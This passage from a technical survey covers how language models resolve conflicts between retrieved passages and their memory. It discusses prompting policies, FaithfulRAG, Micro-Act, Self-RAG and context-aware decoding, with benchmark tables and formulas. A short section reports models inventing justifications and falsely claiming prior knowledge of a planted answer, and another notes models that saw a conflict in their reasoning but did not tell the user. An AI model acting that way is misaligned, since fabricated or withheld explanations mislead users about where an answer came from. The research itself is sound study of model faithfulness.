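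A companion experiment shows that the instruction explains only part of this result. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata found that Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted a false sentence 97.6% of the time with no instruction, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did so even more often, so a document-only instruction could hardly raise their rates. It mattered more for Llama 4 Maverick, which adopted false sentences about well-known subjects 72.0% of the time without the instruction and at least 91% with it. Telling the models to use their own knowledge had a much larger effect, and not only on Claude. GPT-5.5 then adopted the false sentence 6.1% of the time, Gemini 11.8% and Llama 50.6%. For short, clear statements, wording can therefore reduce recent models' use of a document more than it can increase it.

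Longer and stranger passages remain harder. GPT-5.2 lost 31 points on implausible passages, as described earlier, even though the prompt explicitly told it to use only the passage. Sun and colleagues also varied how forcefully they worded their instructions. Scores changed, but models still did worse when the passage contradicted their memory than when it agreed, so stronger wording alone is unlikely to close that gap.

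### Whether the stated reasons explain the choice

The same study of eight configurations asked each model to write out its reasoning, rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and then answer. Jeripity Venkata examined 71 cases in which a model answered a question one way in the conversation setting and the opposite way in the own-knowledge setting. If the reasoning explained the choice, it should have changed along with the answer.

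The model's text changed very little between the conversation and own-knowledge settings, even when its answer changed. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and then measured how similar the two texts were. Pairs with the same answer scored 0.817 and pairs with opposite answers scored 0.784, compared with 0.140 for unrelated questions. In one case, the false document called Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned his 1965 comet and his guitar teaching in both settings, but it accepted in the conversation that another Tsutomu Seki might be a politician and rejected the claim in the own-knowledge setting.

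The similarity score mostly reflects subject matter, so two arguments about the same astronomer would score high even if a single sentence reversed the conclusion. The result does support the narrower point that most of the written reasoning consists of recited facts and reveals little about why the model preferred one source. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed with its answer, and that finding is based on 12 pairs.

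The confidence ratings were somewhat more informative. On obscure subjects, a model with low confidence was more likely to adopt the document's answer. But the ratings accounted for only about 2% of the variation in whether the model had known the fact beforehand, and Claude's ratings were almost unrelated to its choices overall.

The models invented some of their explanations. When a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, but no such village exists. An automatic search flagged 15.2% of Llama's document-following replies for claiming independent knowledge of the false answer, compared with 3.6% to 6.2% for the other configurations. About 40% of the flags were mistaken, so the true rates are lower. Even so, a model's statement that it used the passage, or already knew the answer, is weaker evidence of the answer's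 source than a swap test.

### Asking the model to check the passage first

Engineers may also ask a model to check a passage before using it. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) found that this can cause two opposite problems at once. For each of 3,629 questions about news events, a language model wrote a true passage, a false one and one without the answer. All the prompts gave an exact phrase to use when declining to answer.

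Their baseline prompt let the model use both sources and give the answer it believed correct. A second prompt, Verify, instructed the model to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then either answer mainly from the passage or decline. The results below, in percent, are for events before the models' training data ended.

| Model | Prompt | Gave the false answer (false passage) | Gave the right answer (true passage) |
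|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Baseline | 42.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | Verify | 74.8 | 62.5 |
| o4-mini | Baseline | 33.9 | 85.8 |
| o4-mini | Verify | 87.0 | 64.2 |

Under a strict context-only policy, the rise in false answers is desirable, since they came from the passage. The loss of right answers is bad under any policy, and nearly all of it came from refusals. Asked which caucus two members of Congress had tried to form in 2021, o4-mini with the Verify prompt declined to answer when the passage was true but gave the planted name when it was false. Flaws in the passages may explain some of the refusals. No one checked the answers by hand, and the automatic checks looked only for the answer's words, so some "true" passages may mention the answer without supporting it.

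Models seem to have followed the passage because they were told to prefer it, not because they were asked for a check. On 902 questions about later events, Lai and Huang also tried a prompt called Passage-first, which told the model to prefer the passage in a conflict but didn't ask for a check. With this prompt, all five models gave the passage's false answer between 96.7% and 97.5% of the time. With Verify, the rates were 1.8 to 17.5 points lower. The prompts also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the check.

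Forbidding outside knowledge worked no better than telling the model to prefer the passage. On the same questions, o4-mini gave the passage's false answer 96.6% of the time with a context-only prompt and 97.3% with Passage-first. But models rarely knew anything about these recent events, so the figures mainly show that they could read the passage, not that they could override what they remembered.

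Giving the models an exact phrase for declining didn't stop them from guessing either. When a passage about a recent event lacked the answer, GPT-5.1 with the baseline prompt declined only 59.7% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 27.0%, although each could answer fewer than 5% of such questions without a passage.

Lai and Huang tested a truth-seeking prompt that warned of misleading passages and told the model to give priority to its own knowledge. On questions about older events that GPT-5.1 could answer without a passage, the prompt cut false answers from 33.1% to 12.9%. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point. On questions GPT-5.1 couldn't answer without a passage, the model still gave the false answer 54.1% of the time, because it had no remembered answer to use instead.

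### Choosing a prompt

For a strict policy, a direct instruction is a better starting point than a narrator, for example: "Answer using only the document below. If the document does not state the answer, reply exactly NOT IN DOCUMENT. Do not judge whether the document is true." The last sentence is meant to avoid the refusals that Verify produced. None of these studies tested this exact wording, so it needs the same checks as any other prompt.

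| Choice | When to use it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instruction | The document settles the question, as with a contract or private record | Memorised answers to edited passages |
| Permissive instruction | The passages may be wrong and the model is likely to know the subject | False answers to questions it gets right without a passage, or outdated answers when the passage is newer |
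| Exact phrase for declining | Some passages won't contain the answer | The phrase appears when the passage is sufficient, or an answer appears when it isn't |
| Counterfactual demonstrations | The model still answers from memory under a strict instruction | More refusals or wrong answers with ordinary passages |
| Ordinary demonstrations | Replies have the wrong length or format | Replies match the expected format more often, but the memorisation ratio rises |

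It makes sense to begin without demonstrations. Counterfactual demonstrations produced large gains with GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, but newer models that already follow a false statement in the passage about 98% of the time have little left to gain on similar tests. Demonstrations also lengthen every prompt, and a user who sees their false statements in a log could mistake them for facts.

A prompt that works on one model needs retesting on another. The phrase "based on the given text" helped GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions but made Llama-3-8B less faithful on ConFiQA, as discussed in the section on preference pairs.

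## Having the model compare its own knowledge with the passage

Lai and Huang's Verify prompt, which used a single instruction to check the passage, made models reject many true passages. Self-reflective prompting splits the check into stages. The model writes out its own knowledge, compares it with the passage, judges a draft answer and then answers again. This is meant to find the specific facts on which the model's memory and the passage disagree, so that the model doesn't have to discount its memory in general.

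### FaithfulRAG on one question

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, built a method of this kind that needs no training. They illustrate it with a question from FaithEval: what is the most likely effect when a planet rotates faster after a meteorite impact? In reality, its days become shorter. The supplied passage describes an invented planet, Tranus-4, whose gravity grew stronger as it sped up, so the expected answer is "Planetary gravity will become stronger". Llama-3.1-8B reached that answer in six steps:

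1. Self-knowledge: the model sees only the question and lists the knowledge needed to answer it. It named angular momentum and the law that conserves it.
2. Self-context: from that list, the model writes a background document of about 100 words. It wrote that an impact can transfer momentum to a planet and speed up its rotation.
3. Self-facts: the model breaks the document into short factual statements.
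4. Chunk matching: a program cuts the passage into short chunks of equal length, compares each chunk with each self-fact, and keeps the five closest chunks.
5. Think: the model receives those chunks, labelled "Facts", together with the full passage. It drafts an answer from the chunks and judges whether they are reliable and sufficient. If they aren't, it adds material from the rest of the passage.
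6. Reasoning: the model works through the evidence step by step and gives its final answer. It found a chunk about stronger gravity at the equator of Tranus-4, matched it to one of the options and reported no conflicting information.

The fourth step uses a small embedding model, which turns each self-fact and each chunk into a vector, *f* or *c*. The program then computes their cosine similarity, the same measure that Zhou and colleagues used to choose demonstrations:

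sim(f, c) = (f · c) / (‖f‖ ‖c‖)

A high score means that two texts are about the same thing, but they may agree or contradict each other. The program therefore finds places where a conflict could be, and the model has to detect any conflict.

The final prompt contains the chunks and the passage but not the self-facts, so the model's own beliefs affect the answer only through the choice of chunks. In the planet example, none of the self-facts mentions the length of a day. Because the model never wrote down the belief that contradicts the passage, it had nothing to compare the passage with and reported no conflict.

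### Ignoring the passage and misreading it

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues designed the method after sorting the errors that Llama-3.1-8B made on edited passages. They asked the model each question with and without the passage. If it gave the same wrong answer both times, they called this an overconfidence error, since the model had apparently relied on its memory. If the answer changed to a wrong one that appeared in the passage, they called it an incorrect match, which amounts to a misreading. The table gives each type as a percentage of the SQuAD questions.

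| Method | Overconfidence | Misreading | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 16.4 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Attributed and opinion-based prompts (average) | 11.1 | 11.3 | 6.0 |
| KRE, a role-play prompt | 9.0 | 14.1 | 14.9 |
| Two decoding methods (average) | 9.0 | 16.4 | 6.6 |
| FaithfulRAG | 9.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

The attributed and opinion-based prompts reduced overconfidence by about five points and increased misreading by about four, so total errors fell only from 30.5% to 28.4%. The decoding methods raised the total to about 32%. FaithfulRAG cut total errors to 15.5%. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, FaithfulRAG also made the fewest errors, but its misreading rate was slightly higher than the plain prompt's (6.0% against 5.2%).

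Zhang, Xiang and colleagues conclude that suppressing a model's memory damages its comprehension. Part of the increase in misreadings could simply come from how errors are categorized. When a model answers from memory and ignores the passage, its error counts as overconfidence, and we can't tell whether it would have read the passage correctly. If a prompt makes the model rely less on memory, some of these errors will become misreadings even if it reads no worse than before.

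Results on ordinary SQuAD passages help separate the two explanations. The opinion-based prompt scored 96.0% and the plain prompt 95.2%, so the opinion-based prompt didn't harm reading in general. Context-aware decoding, the subject of the next section, lost 4.1 points and KRE lost 13.8, which suggests that these two methods did harm it.

### Which steps produce the gains

The main tests count an answer as correct if it matches the passage. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. RealtimeQA is the set of news questions Zhou and colleagues used to test abstention.

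| Method | FaithEval | RealtimeQA | MuSiQue | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 7.6 | 28.3 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Passage with plain prompt | 63.3 | 67.3 | 67.8 | 69.5 |
| Best of three other prompts | 68.1 | 76.9 | 70.3 | 73.4 |
| FaithfulRAG | 79.8 | 81.4 | 79.9 | 86.3 |

Accuracy on ordinary passages also rose, by 1.3 points on MuSiQue and 1.4 on SQuAD. But the gains depend heavily on the model. Llama-3.2-3B improved by 12 points on MuSiQue but by three or less on FaithEval and SQuAD, and it lost a point on RealtimeQA. For Qwen2.5-7B on MuSiQue, adding "based on the given text" to the question did slightly better than the whole procedure (78.7% against 78.0%).

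Zhang, Xiang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method. The figures are averages over the same four datasets, again for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81.9 |
| Without self-knowledge | 80.8 |
| Without self-context | 80.0 |
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 79.8 |
| Free-form reasoning instead of the structured steps | 76.0 |
| Important chunks marked in the passage instead of the think stage | 75.2 |
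| Plain chain of thought only | 64.8 |
| Chosen chunks placed before the passage, with no think or reasoning stage | 59.8 |

Plain chain of thought, in which the model reasons before answering, did worse than the plain prompt, which averaged 67.0 across its four scores. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues suggest that a model reasoning freely becomes more likely to discount a passage that contradicts its own knowledge. The structured final prompt leaves less room for this because it tells the model to answer from the "Facts" and consult the full passage if they are not enough.

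The steps in which the model writes out its own knowledge each add only one or two points. No version chose chunks by their similarity to the question alone, so the experiments don't establish that the model's knowledge is needed. Part of the full method's advantage may also come from a worked example in its final prompt, in which the facts state the answer outright. The published prompts for three of the weaker versions contain no example.

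### Reconciling the sources or settling for the passage

A model that copied the passage's answer without consulting its memory would score 100% on both the edited and the ordinary passages, so high accuracy on these tests doesn't show that a model reconciled a conflict. On SQuAD, FaithfulRAG was 14.5 points more accurate than COIECD, one of the two decoding methods, but its memorisation ratio was higher (13.5% against 10.7%). Because FaithfulRAG abandoned memorised answers less consistently, its advantage over COIECD lies in reading the passage more accurately.

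*Micro-Act* (Huo, Li and colleagues, 2025) also has the model compare its own knowledge with the passage. The model states what it knows, then chooses among several actions. It can reason over one source, test whether two statements conflict, or split a comparison that is too complex into smaller ones. The paper tests the method on questions from the same collection of edited MuSiQue and SQuAD passages, but it counts the original answer as correct, so an answer that raised FaithfulRAG's score would be marked wrong here. Llama-3.1-8B scored 9.6% with a plain prompt and 46.6% with Micro-Act. Micro-Act suits a truth-seeking policy and FaithfulRAG a strict one, and a claim that either method "resolves conflicts" means little unless the reader knows which answer was scored as correct.

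Comparing the sources can also lead a model to invent an agreement between them. Huo and colleagues call this over-rationalisation and found it more often in GPT-4o than in the smaller GPT-4o-mini. It was most common when the conflict concerned dates or the meaning of a name. A prompt that asked for a direct side-by-side comparison lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 43.8% to 34.0%, whereas Micro-Act raised it to 59.5%. A model can still reach the right answer through weak reasoning. When memory and passage disagreed over whether Paul Eugène Gillon was French or Norwegian, the model chose French partly because an appointment in 2010 seemed too long ago.

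A reply that tells the user about the conflict would be better evidence of reconciliation. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models for this, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They kept only questions that all five reliably answered without a passage, then supplied a passage supporting a wrong option and asked for an answer with a short justification. Only about a third of the justifications mentioned the conflict. The most common failure was silent adoption, in which the model followed the passage without comment. Gemini and Qwen3.6-27B also quite often flagged the conflict but still followed the passage. This is a failure for a truth-seeking system but close to ideal for a strict one.

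Gemini and the two open-weight models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification shown to the user, so they sometimes noticed a conflict without reporting it. The other unreported conflicts seem to have gone unnoticed. When Luo and colleagues embedded false documents in realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible ones but only about a quarter of the most plausible. A comparison step is therefore likely to miss the errors that users would also miss.

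These models had no instruction to report conflicts, but a designer can add one. A prompt in *MemToC* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between a model's memory and the output of software tools, tells the model to "state the discrepancy explicitly in one sentence" before its final answer. The same instruction would suit retrieved passages equally well, but a model can report only the conflicts it notices.

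### Training the model to grade its own sentences

An earlier method built the self-check into the model through training. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, added special tokens to the vocabulary of Llama 2, with which the model comments on its own work as it writes. There are four types of these reflection tokens:

| Type | Question it answers | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Would fetching passages help? | yes, no, continue |
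| IsRel | Is this passage useful for the question? | relevant, irrelevant |
| IsSup | Does the passage support the sentence just written? | fully, partially, not at all |
| IsUse | Is the response useful? | 1 to 5 |

To create training data, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label between 4,000 and 20,000 examples of each type and trained a second model, the critic, to imitate those labels. The critic then inserted reflection tokens into 150,000 example answers, and the main model learned to predict the text and the tokens together. (*Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026), which still uses Self-RAG as a baseline, describes this stage as including reinforcement learning, but it used only ordinary next-token prediction. Rewards for individual reasoning steps came with later methods.)

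When the trained model answers a question, it first predicts whether to retrieve. If it does, it writes a candidate next sentence for each passage and grades each candidate with the other three types of token. A search procedure then ranks the candidates by this score:

score = p(sentence) + w₁·s(IsRel) + w₂·s(IsSup) + w₃·s(IsUse)

p(sentence) is the probability that the model gives the sentence, and each *s* is the probability of the best value of that token type divided by the total probability of all its values. The default weights are 1 for relevance, 1 for support and 0.5 for usefulness. Suppose one candidate has a sentence probability of 0.6 and a support score of 0.2, while another has 0.3 and 0.8. If both score 0.9 for relevance and 0.6 for usefulness, the totals are 2.0 and 2.3, so the second candidate ranks higher, although the first would rank higher without the support term.

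An engineer can change the scoring weights without retraining. A larger weight on support made citations more accurate but lowered an automatic measure of fluency. By default, the model can skip retrieval and answer from memory, and it can select an unsupported sentence if the alternatives score worse. For a stricter policy, an engineer can make the system always retrieve and discard any sentence that the model marks as unsupported.

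Self-RAG checks the draft against the passage but doesn't elicit what the model believed beforehand, so it can catch an unsupported sentence without detecting a conflict between that belief and the passage. The model also grades its own draft, though Asai and colleagues found that people who checked a small sample mostly agreed with its relevance and support tokens. On edited SQuAD passages, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues later measured 62.0% for Self-RAG and 69.5% for Llama-3.1-8B with a plain prompt, but Self-RAG's base model is a generation older, so the gap is weak evidence about the method.

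### When the draft and the passage disagree

Self-reflection relies on a model being able to correct its own draft against the passage. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (October 2026), Li, Shi and Li tested whether models can do this. They made two versions of the supporting text for each question, one original and one with the answer replaced. A model reasoned from one version, then received the other along with its earlier reasoning, called a trace. Its final answer showed whether it followed the trace or the new text. The results below are for Qwen3-14B on 638 pairs of texts from HotpotQA, another set of questions that require several facts.

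| How the model gave its final answer | Followed the current text (%) | Repeated the old trace (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Continued from the trace | 14.1 | 72.2 |
| Continued, with an instruction to verify the trace | 12.9 | 73.6 |
| Answered in a separate call, given the trace and then the text | 60.1 | 34.0 |
| Reasoned afresh, given the trace as notes that might be wrong | 86.6 | 4.4 |

With fresh reasoning, the model came close to the 90.2% it achieved when it first reasoned from the same texts. More reasoning can therefore help a great deal, provided it starts from the current passage. The instruction to verify did not help, but the model wrote only about nine tokens after the old trace, which left room for a short answer but not for a check. A prompt that makes the model write out its check might do better.

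Much of the benefit of the separate call came from putting the text last. When Li and colleagues placed the text before the trace, Qwen3-14B followed it only 28.8% of the time. The same change lowered the rate by 36 points for Gemma4-E4B but by only seven for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Irrelevant paragraphs also weakened the correction, reducing Qwen3-14B's rate from 60.1% to 45.5%.

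The traces in this experiment came from another version of the text, not from memory. The closest match to a memory conflict is the half of the tests in which the trace gave the original answer and the current text gave the edited one. In that half, the separate call followed the current text 47.5% of the time, while fresh reasoning followed it 83.4% of the time. When the two versions were swapped, the separate call followed the current text 72.7% of the time. Models seem less likely to abandon an old conclusion when their memory may support it. Similarly, Jeripity Venkata found that models adopted a false sentence less often once the conversation contained their own earlier answer. Asking a model to state its belief first can therefore strengthen the belief that the passage is supposed to override. FaithfulRAG may partly avoid this problem because it leaves the self-facts out of the final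 prompt.

However, when the trace and text agreed, removing the trace lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points on HotpotQA and 10 to 19 on MuSiQue, across three models. Most of the trace's benefit came from its last line, which states the conclusion and is also the part that causes errors when it is out of date. A summary of the relevant sentences, about as long as the trace, worked roughly as well on HotpotQA and slightly better on MuSiQue. Li and colleagues used the datasets' own annotations to pick those sentences, but a deployed system would have to find them itself. Even so, a system that carries notes from one step to the next would do well to keep the evidence and omit the conclusion.

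Longer reasoning can still be harmful when the passage contains no answer. On PFaithBench, built-in thinking made most of the models answer more of the questions they should have declined. Li and colleagues' conflict tests did not cover this case, because they always supplied a text that contained an answer.

### Counting the extra calls

| Method | Model calls for one question | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
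| Plain prompt | 1 | None |
| Closed-book answer, then answer with the passage | 2 | A comparison of the two answers |
| FaithfulRAG | 4 | A small embedding model |
| Micro-Act | Varies, up to a fixed limit | 2.8 times the input tokens of a simpler method that states its knowledge and then answers |
| Self-RAG | No separate checking calls | Training, and up to ten candidate sentences per step with five passages |
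| Reasoning afresh after a draft | At least 2 | About twice as much generated text |

FaithfulRAG's first three calls depend only on the question, so a system can run them while it waits for the retriever. Huo and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o, Micro-Act takes 0.6 seconds longer and costs $0.008 more per question than the simpler method.

For many systems, the two-call check is the better place to start. The model answers once without the passage and once with it, in separate conversations so that the first answer can't influence the second, and a program or a judge model compares the results. If the answers differ, there is likely a conflict, even when the model would have adopted the passage without mentioning one. Under a strict policy, the system can return the second answer and log the disagreement for review. A truth-seeking system still has to choose which answer to trust, and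 methods that use the model's confidence to do this are covered under the handling of wrong passages.

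## Context-aware decoding: amplifying what the passage changes

The two-call check compares a finished answer written with the passage to one written without it. Context-aware decoding (CAD), which Shi and colleagues introduced in the paper that the World Cup example comes from, makes a similar comparison at every token. It runs the model with and without the passage, then further raises the probability of the tokens that the passage made more likely.

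### From a ratio to a formula

At each step, CAD takes the ordinary prediction with the passage and multiplies it by a correction:

p̃(v) ∝ p(v | c, x, y) × [p(v | c, x, y) / p(v | x, y)]^α

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The ratio in brackets is above 1 for tokens that the passage makes more likely and below 1 for tokens it makes less likely. The contrast strength, alpha (α), sets how much the ratio counts. When α is 0, the model decodes as usual.

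A program would normally do this with logits. The logarithm of a token's probability equals its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, and softmax ignores such constants. Taking logarithms and collecting terms therefore gives:

p̃ = softmax[(1 + α) · z_with − α · z_without]

Here z_with and z_without are the model's logits with and without the passage.

The logarithm of the ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the token and the passage, given the question and the answer so far. PMI is symmetric, so if the passage makes a token 1.5 times as likely, the token makes the passage 1.5 times as likely, by Bayes' rule. CAD therefore favours tokens that would help someone guess which passage the model had received. These tokens often come from the passage's answer, but they can come from any distinctive phrase in the passage, whether or not it answers the question.

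*Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) had already used PMI to penalise text that would be likely whatever the source, applying the penalty or not depending on the model's uncertainty at each step. Shi and colleagues apply their PMI adjustment at every step with a fixed strength.

### The World Cup question again

Suppose "Two" and "Three" are the only possible tokens and the model gives them the invented probabilities below. The passage supports "Three", but not strongly enough for greedy decoding to choose it.

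| Token | Without passage | With passage | Ratio | CAD, α = 0.5 | CAD, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Two" | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| "Three" | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

At α = 1, "Three" scores 0.45 × 1.50 = 0.675 and "Two" scores 0.55 × 0.79 = 0.432. Dividing each score by their sum gives probabilities of 61% and 39%. Greedy decoding now outputs "Three", while sampling would still produce "Two" about two times in five.

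Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, give a general formula for the strength at which a preference between two tokens reverses. Let L be the log odds of "Three" against "Two", which are −0.20 with the passage and −0.85 without it. In terms of α, the reversal comes at:

α* = −L_with / (L_with − L_without) = 0.20 / 0.65 ≈ 0.31

The formula also shows that CAD can help only when the passage moves the odds towards the right answer, but not far enough to make it the most probable. If the model misreads the passage and the odds move away from the right answer, no positive α will produce it. If the right answer is already the most probable with the passage, greedy decoding finds it without CAD.

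### The same arithmetic with a wrong passage

Suppose the probabilities in the table stay the same, but Argentina had really won two titles and the passage came from a careless fan page. Ordinary greedy decoding would still answer "Two", which is now correct, while CAD at any strength above 0.31 would wrongly answer "Three". The calculation doesn't change because the formula has no term for which source is true. "Three" would count as a success only under a strict context-only policy.

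CAD can also cause an error when the model's memory and the passage are both right. Suppose the model gives the correct answer, "Two", a probability of 95% without the passage and 80% with it, perhaps because the passage says "two titles" but also mentions three lost finals. The passage has raised "Three" from 5% to 20%. CAD amplifies this fourfold increase, and at α = 1 "Three" wins with 54%.

### The likeness to image guidance

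Shi and colleagues compare CAD to classifier-free guidance, a standard technique in image generation. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) applied it to diffusion models, which create a picture by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the network estimates the noise once with a label, such as a breed of dog, and once without it. The program combines the estimates as (1 + w) times the labelled one minus w times the unlabelled one, which is CAD's formula with w in place of α. Stronger guidance improves the quality of each picture but reduces the variety among them.

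Ho and Salimans had to train their network to work without a label, by dropping labels at random. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* that a language model needs no such training, because it can already continue a text whose beginning is missing. They write the strength as γ, which equals 1 + α, so their setting of γ = 1.5 corresponds to α = 0.5.

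Their contrasting input drops almost the whole prompt, whereas CAD drops the passage and keeps the question. Their results still show a drawback relevant to CAD. At γ = 1.5, LLaMA-7B improved from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, but fell from 56.0% to 52.7% on TriviaQA questions asked without any passage. The three larger LLaMA models showed the same pattern. These results are consistent with guidance helping answers that depend on the prompt and harming those that depend on memory, though other differences between the two tests could contribute.

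### The original results

Shi and colleagues tested eight models in 2023, two each from the OPT, GPT-Neo, LLaMA and FLAN-T5 families. All are now several generations old. For summaries of news articles, they set α to 0.5 and sampled tokens. With LLaMA-30B on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, context-aware decoding raised an automatic measure of factual consistency from 76.8 to 87.8 and a measure of overlap with human-written summaries from 25.8 to 31.8. Both measures improved for all eight models.

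One article reported the death of an Irish actor named Lally. The summary from ordinary decoding called him a "Westminister actor" and gave his age as 82, neither of which the article supported. CAD's summary named two of the series he had appeared in and added nothing false. CAD had no single memorised answer to override here, so it more likely helped by lowering the probability of details that often appear in obituaries.

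The knowledge-conflict experiments used greedy decoding with α set to 1. The table shows exact-match accuracy in percent, first with ordinary decoding and then with CAD. In MemoTrap, a model must end a well-known proverb with an unusual word, such as finishing "Better late than" with "early". For this test, CAD treats the instruction as the context and removes it from the contrasting prompt.

| Model | MemoTrap | Natural Questions, ordinary passages | NQ-Swap |
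|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 28.4 → 41.0 | 29.4 → 35.5 | 14.7 → 29.0 |
| GPT-Neo-20B | 37.1 → 57.3 | 22.8 → 32.1 | 16.1 → 36.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 25.8 → 50.6 | 23.8 → 34.0 | 9.6 → 37.7 |
| FLAN-T5, 3B | 69.2 → 72.2 | 81.8 → 80.3 | 71.4 → 73.3 |
| FLAN-T5, 11B | 82.0 → 88.7 | 85.5 → 82.5 | 73.0 → 77.1 |

LLaMA-30B's score on NQ-Swap almost quadrupled, but the model still missed more than 60% of the questions. It also gained ten points on ordinary passages, which contained nothing false. Part of its improvement on NQ-Swap may therefore come from better reading comprehension, or from giving the short answers that exact match requires, rather than from overriding its memory.

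FLAN-T5, the only family trained to follow instructions, gained little from CAD and lost 1.5 to 3 points on ordinary passages. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to its training, which included Natural Questions. That may be part of the reason, but later models also lost accuracy on ordinary passages. A simpler explanation is that when a model already uses its passages well, CAD can't improve its answers much and can make some of them worse.

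Shi and colleagues also report that the benefit on conflict tasks grew with model size in tests of OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. The trend is less clear in their table, where OPT-13B gained 18.1 points on NQ-Swap and OPT-30B gained only 14.3.

### Running it

Shi, Han and colleagues, in *Context-aware decoding*, the code they released with the paper, include an example from NQ-Swap. One prompt contains an edited passage, according to which the fourth season of *Chicago Fire* had 1,078 episodes, followed by the question of how many episodes it had. The other contains only the question. With α = 1, the program gives the first prompt a weight of 2 and the second a weight of −1. It then repeats these steps:

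1. Run the model on both prompts and read the logits for the whole vocabulary.
2. Multiply each set of logits by its weight and add them.
3. Apply softmax and choose a token, either greedily or by sampling.
4. Append that token to both prompts, so that the two predictions always continue the same answer.
5. Stop when the chosen token is the one that marks the end of the text.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. If each prompt were extended with its own most likely token, the two answers would soon diverge, and the difference between their logits would no longer measure the effect of the passage.

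The first step rules out most commercial interfaces. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) note in *AdaCAD* that services such as GPT-4 often don't provide logits, and Jiang and colleagues (2026) report the same limitation, naming Claude as well. Log probabilities would work equally well, since they differ from logits only by a constant, but an interface that returns them for just the top few tokens isn't enough. A token on one list may be missing from the other, which leaves its ratio unknown. In practice, CAD is for open-weight models that an engineer hosts.

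The second run doubles the work for each new token but less than doubles the work of reading the prompts, because the contrasting prompt omits the passage. Shi and colleagues' code puts the two runs on separate processors. They can then happen at the same time, so the user's wait need not double. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, guidance of this kind was not widely used when running language models.

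### What to remove from the contrasting prompt

CAD amplifies every difference between the two prompts, so the contrasting prompt should omit the passage and otherwise match the original as closely as possible. The question, the chat formatting and any instructions about length or style should appear in both. If "answer in one word" appeared only in the prompt with the passage, CAD would amplify the effect of that instruction too.

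Instructions that refer to the passage are harder to handle. Suppose a prompt tells the model to answer only from the document and to decline if the answer isn't there. When the document doesn't contain the answer, the model declines with a probability of 60% and gives its memorised answer with a probability of 40%. An engineer builds the contrasting prompt by deleting the document but keeping the instruction. The model now declines with a probability of 95% and gives the memorised answer with a probability of 5%. Because declining is less likely with the document than without it, CAD reduces its probability further. At α = 1, the memorised answer has a probability of 89%, even though the engineer wanted the model to decline.

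If the engineer removes the instruction too, the contrasting prompt becomes a plain closed-book question. The model might then have a 90% probability of answering from memory and a 10% probability of declining, and CAD would raise the probability of declining from 60% to 95%. The input probabilities are invented, but the 95% follows from the formula. Because CAD can change how often a model declines, a test of it should include passages without an answer, and NQ-Swap has no such passages.

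Another option is to replace the passage instead of deleting it. *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao et al., 2024) uses irrelevant passages, chosen to be misleading, as the contrast. Both prompts then contain a document, so an instruction that mentions a document makes sense in each, and less of the difference between their outputs should come from layout. However, CAD will also push the output away from whatever the replacement suggests.

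### Choosing alpha

Shi and colleagues found that setting α to 0.5 improved on ordinary decoding across the datasets they examined, and that higher values helped further where the passage conflicted with the model's memory. They used 1 for conflict tests, which suits a dataset in which every passage contradicts the expected answer, but few real collections are like that.

Wang and colleagues tuned α for Llama-3-8B on five datasets without planted conflicts, using 500 validation questions for each. The best values were 0.25 for three datasets and 0.5 for two. Average accuracy was 59.2% with these settings and 43.3% with α = 1, but ordinary greedy decoding averaged 62.9% and did better than tuned CAD on all five datasets. A search over α should therefore include zero, and the validation questions should contain conflicts about as often as real questions do.

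The reversal formula can reduce the computation needed to search for α. An engineer can store both sets of logits at the first token of each answer and calculate the α at which that token would change. Sorting the questions by this value shows roughly how many wrong answers a given α would correct and how many right answers it would make wrong, without regenerating any answers. The estimate covers only the first token, so the final candidate values of α still need a full test.

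### Tokens on which no fact depends

In theory, as Shi and colleagues note in a footnote, CAD does not change the prediction for a token if the passage has no bearing on it. The predictions with and without the passage are then equal, so every ratio is 1, whatever the value of α. In practice, a passage changes much more than the facts available to the model. After an encyclopedia article, for example, the model may be more likely to write a full sentence instead of a single word, or to put a different punctuation mark after a name. CAD amplifies these small differences with the same α as the factual ones.

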